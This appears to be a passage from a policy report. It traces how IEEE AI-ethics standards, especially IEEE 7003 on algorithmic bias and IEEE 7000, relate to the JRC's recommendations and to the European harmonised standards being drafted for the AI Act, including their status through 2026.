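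That made P7003 look well ahead, which was one of the JRC's main reasons for recommending it. P7003 lost that lead when ISO/IEC (2024) published TS 12791 before IEEE had finished its own standard. TS 12791 covers many of the same topics, including stakeholders, data sources, risk management and acceptance criteria. However, it applies only to classification and regression by machine learning, while the P7003 draft also covered systems based on fixed rules.

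IEEE approved the final version of P7003, IEEE 7003-2024, on 11 December 2024 and published it on 24 January 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The standard centres on a "bias profile", which describes what the system is for, whom it affects and what risks of bias it carries. The provider uses the profile to weigh these risks and revisits it at regular intervals or when the system moves to a new setting. This partly fills the three gaps the JRC identified, some more than others.

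The most progress seems to be on go or no-go decisions. According to IEEE, an organisation can use its bias profile to decide whether to fix an algorithm or stop using it. The decision and the reasons for it should then be on record, though the provider still sets the threshold.

Ansgar Koene, a former chair of the working group, offers a rule of thumb for identifying justified bias. If a difference in output does not come from a task-relevant difference in the input, the bias is probably unwanted. This rule would catch a hiring tool that marks down women's names, but it is less helpful when people disagree about what is relevant. For example, an employer may consider recent experience essential, but the rule does not determine whether preferring it is fair when that counts against people who took time off to raise children, most of whom are women.

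The standard is weakest on measures and thresholds. IEEE's official summary lists criteria for choosing validation data, guidance on the limits within which an algorithm is safe to use, and ways to manage users' expectations, but it does not mention numerical limits on bias or a method for choosing between measures. A short summary may omit such things, but there is also reason to doubt that the standard could supply them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a study of how flaws in data lead to discrimination, concludes that researchers still know too little about the relative importance of different data biases and how they interact. It proposes a "Data Bias Profile" for documenting such flaws in numbers and calls on other researchers to develop it further.

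### Should a technical committee decide what is unfair?

Some critics object to settling these matters in a standard at all. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the AI Act hands difficult questions about values to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. If a committee answers them alone, it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so. If it seeks agreement among everyone with a stake, it may never get it, because experts have not settled how to detect and reduce bias. The standard could end up too vague to help, or too rigid for the many situations in which people use AI. Davis and Schmidt are writing about the European bodies, but the objection applies at least as strongly to IEEE, a private association with no mandate under EU law.

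Part of the reply is that a committee works from existing law. Davis and Schmidt themselves note that EU fundamental rights guide European standard-writers, who also do not need to reach a worldwide consensus. Legislators and courts have already decided that sex discrimination in hiring is wrong, and a standard need only help providers find it. IEEE can add that it sought a balance of academia, industry and civil society in its working group, and included lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. That should make the text better informed, but it does not give the group authority to decide for the public.

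A stronger defence is that IEEE 7003 mostly prescribes a process. It requires a provider to look for bias, justify any bias it keeps and record its reasons, without specifying which biases are fair. But this leaves that decision to the provider, which has a commercial interest in the answer and even less claim than a committee to speak for the public.

The objection is therefore strongest where the JRC wanted more detail. Committees can reasonably standardise how to test for bias and what to document. But a threshold fixes how much unequal treatment people must accept, and the more precisely a committee sets one, the more it needs a mandate from lawmakers.

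## What European standard-writers did with the recommendations, 2023 to 2026

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, four months after the JRC published its analysis of IEEE documents. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation is not on the list, which fits the most likely explanation for the missing Article 11 scores. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Standards in support of AI Act*, the two bodies had until April 2025 to deliver. They missed that deadline, and a new request in 2025, after the AI Act became law, moved it to August 2026.

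The JRC published a second analysis in the same month as the first request, this time of JTC 21's own work plan. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) found that the international standards JTC 21 was considering already met part of the Act's requirements. JTC 21 also planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. For the rest, the researchers suggested additions to those standards and, where possible, pointed to "additional relevant existing standards". The abstract does not name these, so they may or may not include the three IEEE standards the researchers had recommended in January.

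### The JRC's criteria of October 2024

The JRC advised the drafters again in October 2024, in a policy brief called *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Soler Garrido, who had led the IEEE analysis, was its first author. The brief names ISO and IEC as the international bodies whose work Europe can adopt, and does not mention IEEE. The JRC may have left IEEE out because ISO/IEC texts were much easier for a European committee to adopt and JTC 21 already had 37 activities on its list, rather than because it had changed its mind about the IEEE standards.

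Most of the brief is about what a harmonised standard should contain, and several of its criteria echo the JRC's complaints about the IEEE documents.

A standard has to address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. IEEE 7000 had an advantage here over ISO/IEC 23894, which covers risks to the organisation. Yet the JRC called the focus on individuals "a novel aspect for AI standardisation" and compared it only with ISO/IEC work. That is defensible because IEEE 7000 is not specific to AI, but a drafter who read only the brief would not have learned that a method for finding harms to people had already been published.

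The JRC also wanted standards to cover a product's whole life, from the first idea to monitoring in use. IEEE 7000 does not adequately cover the period after launch, and neither P2841 nor IEEE 7010 focuses on the individual product.

Assessors must be able to check the requirements. The JRC ruled out documents that contain only guidance and warned that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be "highly counterproductive". The ECPAIS criteria have this fault.

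The JRC accepted that a standard cannot set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every system. It said a standard should instead explain how providers are to choose them and what evidence they must keep to justify the choice. If the same applies to bias, IEEE 7003 could be useful in Europe without a numerical limit on unfairness. It would still need a method for choosing between measures of bias, which is where it seems weakest.

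Finally, the JRC wanted standards to keep up with current technology. They should work for a high-risk system containing a general-purpose model, such as a recruitment tool built on a large language model. The JRC noted that existing international standards did not cover many modern systems, including those that use generative AI. The IEEE texts it had reviewed were even older, with the latest dating from January 2022.

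### Why JTC 21 wrote its own standards

European standard-writers prefer to adopt international standards where they can. The European Commission expects them to write new ones only where the international text does not fit the Act. In September 2024, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps run, reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO/IEC. The reason was "the specificities of the European context".

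The newsletter gives no further explanation, but one reason was probably ISO/IEC's focus on risks to organisations, which the JRC's brief had criticised. A joint text would also have needed the agreement of countries where the AI Act does not apply. Working alone gave JTC 21 more freedom to follow the law, but took longer. The JRC reported that experts had struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, and that this had caused delays.

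The decision also made IEEE's best route into European standards less valuable. IEEE 7000 had become an ISO/IEC standard in 2022, so JTC 21 could adopt it whole. But adopting a standard does not necessarily make it a harmonised one. For example, CEN and CENELEC began a public enquiry in November 2025 on directly adopting ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, but they still had to write EN 18286 for the Act's quality management requirements. If IEEE 7000 were adopted, it would probably also be a European standard that gives no presumption of conformity.

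JTC 21 is still working jointly on a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, with ISO/IEC in the lead. The standard describes what a logging system must be able to do and how to structure the information it records. European drafters therefore have less need to borrow P7001's advice on logs, for which the JRC knew of no ISO/IEC counterpart in 2023.

### The European standards and their status

The table matches the main gaps found in 2023 with the European standards that should fill them. For the six drafts, the last column gives the position in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (December 2025).

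| Subject | What the JRC found missing or weak in IEEE documents | European standard | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Priority for health, safety and rights; risks after launch; risks specific to AI | prEN 18228 | Drafting |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | Items for the instructions for use; means of control; reliable explanations | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry planned for January 2026 |
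| Accuracy and robustness | Test methods; evaluation of whole systems | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Methods for resisting attacks | prEN 18282 | Redrafting |
| Bias | Choice of measures and thresholds; which biases are justified | prEN 18283 | Drafting |
| Datasets | Responsibility for data quality | prEN 18284 | Drafting |
| Quality management | Most of Article 17 (best score 0.38) | EN 18286:2026 | Published in July 2026; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |

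When CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) appeared at the end of July 2026, EN 18286 was the first standard for the AI Act to be published. The six others were therefore still unpublished a few days before the August deadline. EN 18286 also appears to be the only one referenced in the Official Journal by December 2026.

Several of the drafts were still some way from enquiry, the stage at which anyone in a member country can read a draft and comment on it. The risk management group was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. It had also set aside material for a catalogue of risks to finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to it in 2026. Such a catalogue could supply some of the detail on AI risks that the JRC found lacking in both IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 23894.

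The Commission had reviewed the cybersecurity draft and found it not yet good enough to give a presumption of conformity, so the group began a thorough rewrite. The group on datasets was asking for more contributions. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. They also said they would check every requested standard before its enquiry, which should reveal problems like those in the cybersecurity draft earlier.

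The planned contents address some of the JRC's criticisms better than others. The dataset standard is to go well beyond bias and include ways of measuring whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. The transparency work can build on ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the information people need about an AI system. The JRC suggested it in 2023, and ISO and IEC have since published it.

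The bias standard may not settle the hardest question that P7003 left open, which is what counts as unwanted bias. JTC 21 intends the standard to provide measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the AI Act. Within the limits set by the Act, the company that makes the system and the organisation that uses it seem to have a large say in what counts as unwanted, much as they do under IEEE 7003. Until the text is public, it is hard to judge how tightly the requirements restrict them.

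EN 18286 is the only part of this work that is finished. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard sets out how a provider in any sector should run a quality management system, including control of the system's life cycle and documentation.

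This citation may not give providers a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the article EN 18286 mainly serves. In its 2025 request, the European Commission describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15. CEN-CENELEC promises a "clearer route" to showing conformity with Article 17, which is a weaker claim. Before relying on the standard, a provider should check the annex that links it to the Act.

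### Traces of IEEE in the European texts

One draft does refer to an IEEE standard by name. CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (prEN 18274, 2025) sets out what people who advise organisations on AI ethics should know and be able to do. It recommends that they promote the relevance of other roles, including value leads, risk leads, user advocates and transparency managers, "as outlined in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022", the international edition of IEEE 7000. An annex discusses how the draft relates to the IEEE standard.

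This is far from adoption, because an organisation could comply with the draft without using IEEE 7000 at all. A standard can make another document binding by listing it as a normative reference, which means that users must apply the cited parts in order to comply, but the draft has no normative references. Its sentence about the IEEE roles uses "should", which marks a recommendation, and the annex is informative.

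The draft is also outside the ten subjects of the Commission's request, so complying with it would not help a provider gain a presumption of conformity. The enquiry closed on 11 December 2025, and CEN plans to publish the final standard in July 2027, so the reference to IEEE could still change or disappear.

IEEE's influence on the other drafts is harder to trace. JTC 21's projects are confidential while experts work on them, and the experts can borrow an idea from IEEE without citing it. The JRC had suggested working the useful parts of IEEE documents into European texts, which might leave little trace beyond a bibliography entry. JTC 21 is preparing guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues during an AI system's life, a subject very close to that of IEEE 7000. A missing citation in the public material is therefore weak evidence that the drafters ignored the JRC's advice.

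In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders may eventually be able to see more of the process.

### How the law changed after the scoring

The JRC scored the IEEE documents against the proposed AI Act, which legislators changed before it became law. The largest addition, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), was a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The request for standards on high-risk systems does not cover the duties in that chapter, so the chapter has little effect on the scores. General-purpose models are still relevant because providers now build high-risk products on them.

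Some of the articles that the JRC scored changed too:

- Risk management: the proposal referred to "known and foreseeable risks" in general. The 2024 law specifies risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which adds weight to the JRC's complaint that IEEE 7000 is neutral about values.
- Data quality: the proposal required data to be "free of errors and complete". The law requires this only "to the best extent possible", a standard that providers have a realistic chance of meeting.
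- Bias: under the proposal, providers had to examine their data for possible bias. The law also requires them to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate it, which makes the subject of P7003 more important than it was when the JRC scored the draft.

These changes would probably shift a few scores slightly but not change which documents were most useful. The law also gained a requirement that some organisations, mainly public bodies and providers of public services, assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. None of the articles in the JRC's comparison covered this, but IEEE 7000's method of asking who might suffer harm could help with such an assessment. JTC 21 is working on a document on the subject.

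In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should apply only once standards and other support were ready. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, sets later dates. For the sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the law firm Arthur Cox gives the date as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original. For AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. JTC 21 therefore has more time to finish the standards, though providers will need some of that time to apply them.

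### What a provider gains from an IEEE standard today

A company that makes a recruitment tool can prepare for December 2027 by using IEEE 7000 to look for harms, IEEE 7003 to check for bias and IEEE 7001 to plan its logs. The European standards on these subjects are not yet available, so these IEEE standards may be the most practical starting point.

The company can also use this work in its compliance file. Under Annex IV of the Act, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe how it meets the requirements and list the other standards it has used. The company can list IEEE 7003 and attach its bias profile as evidence. An authority may find this persuasive but does not have to presume that the tool complies, so the company must show how its work meets each requirement and fill the gaps itself, including those the JRC identified in 2023.

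The company also risks the European standards turning out differently. If the final bias standard requires a particular way of choosing measures, for example, the company may have to repeat some tests to gain the presumption of conformity. Records of the data, the people affected and the reasons for each decision are more likely to remain useful.

For providers of biometric systems, relying on IEEE standards alone has a more immediate cost, the fee for a notified body.
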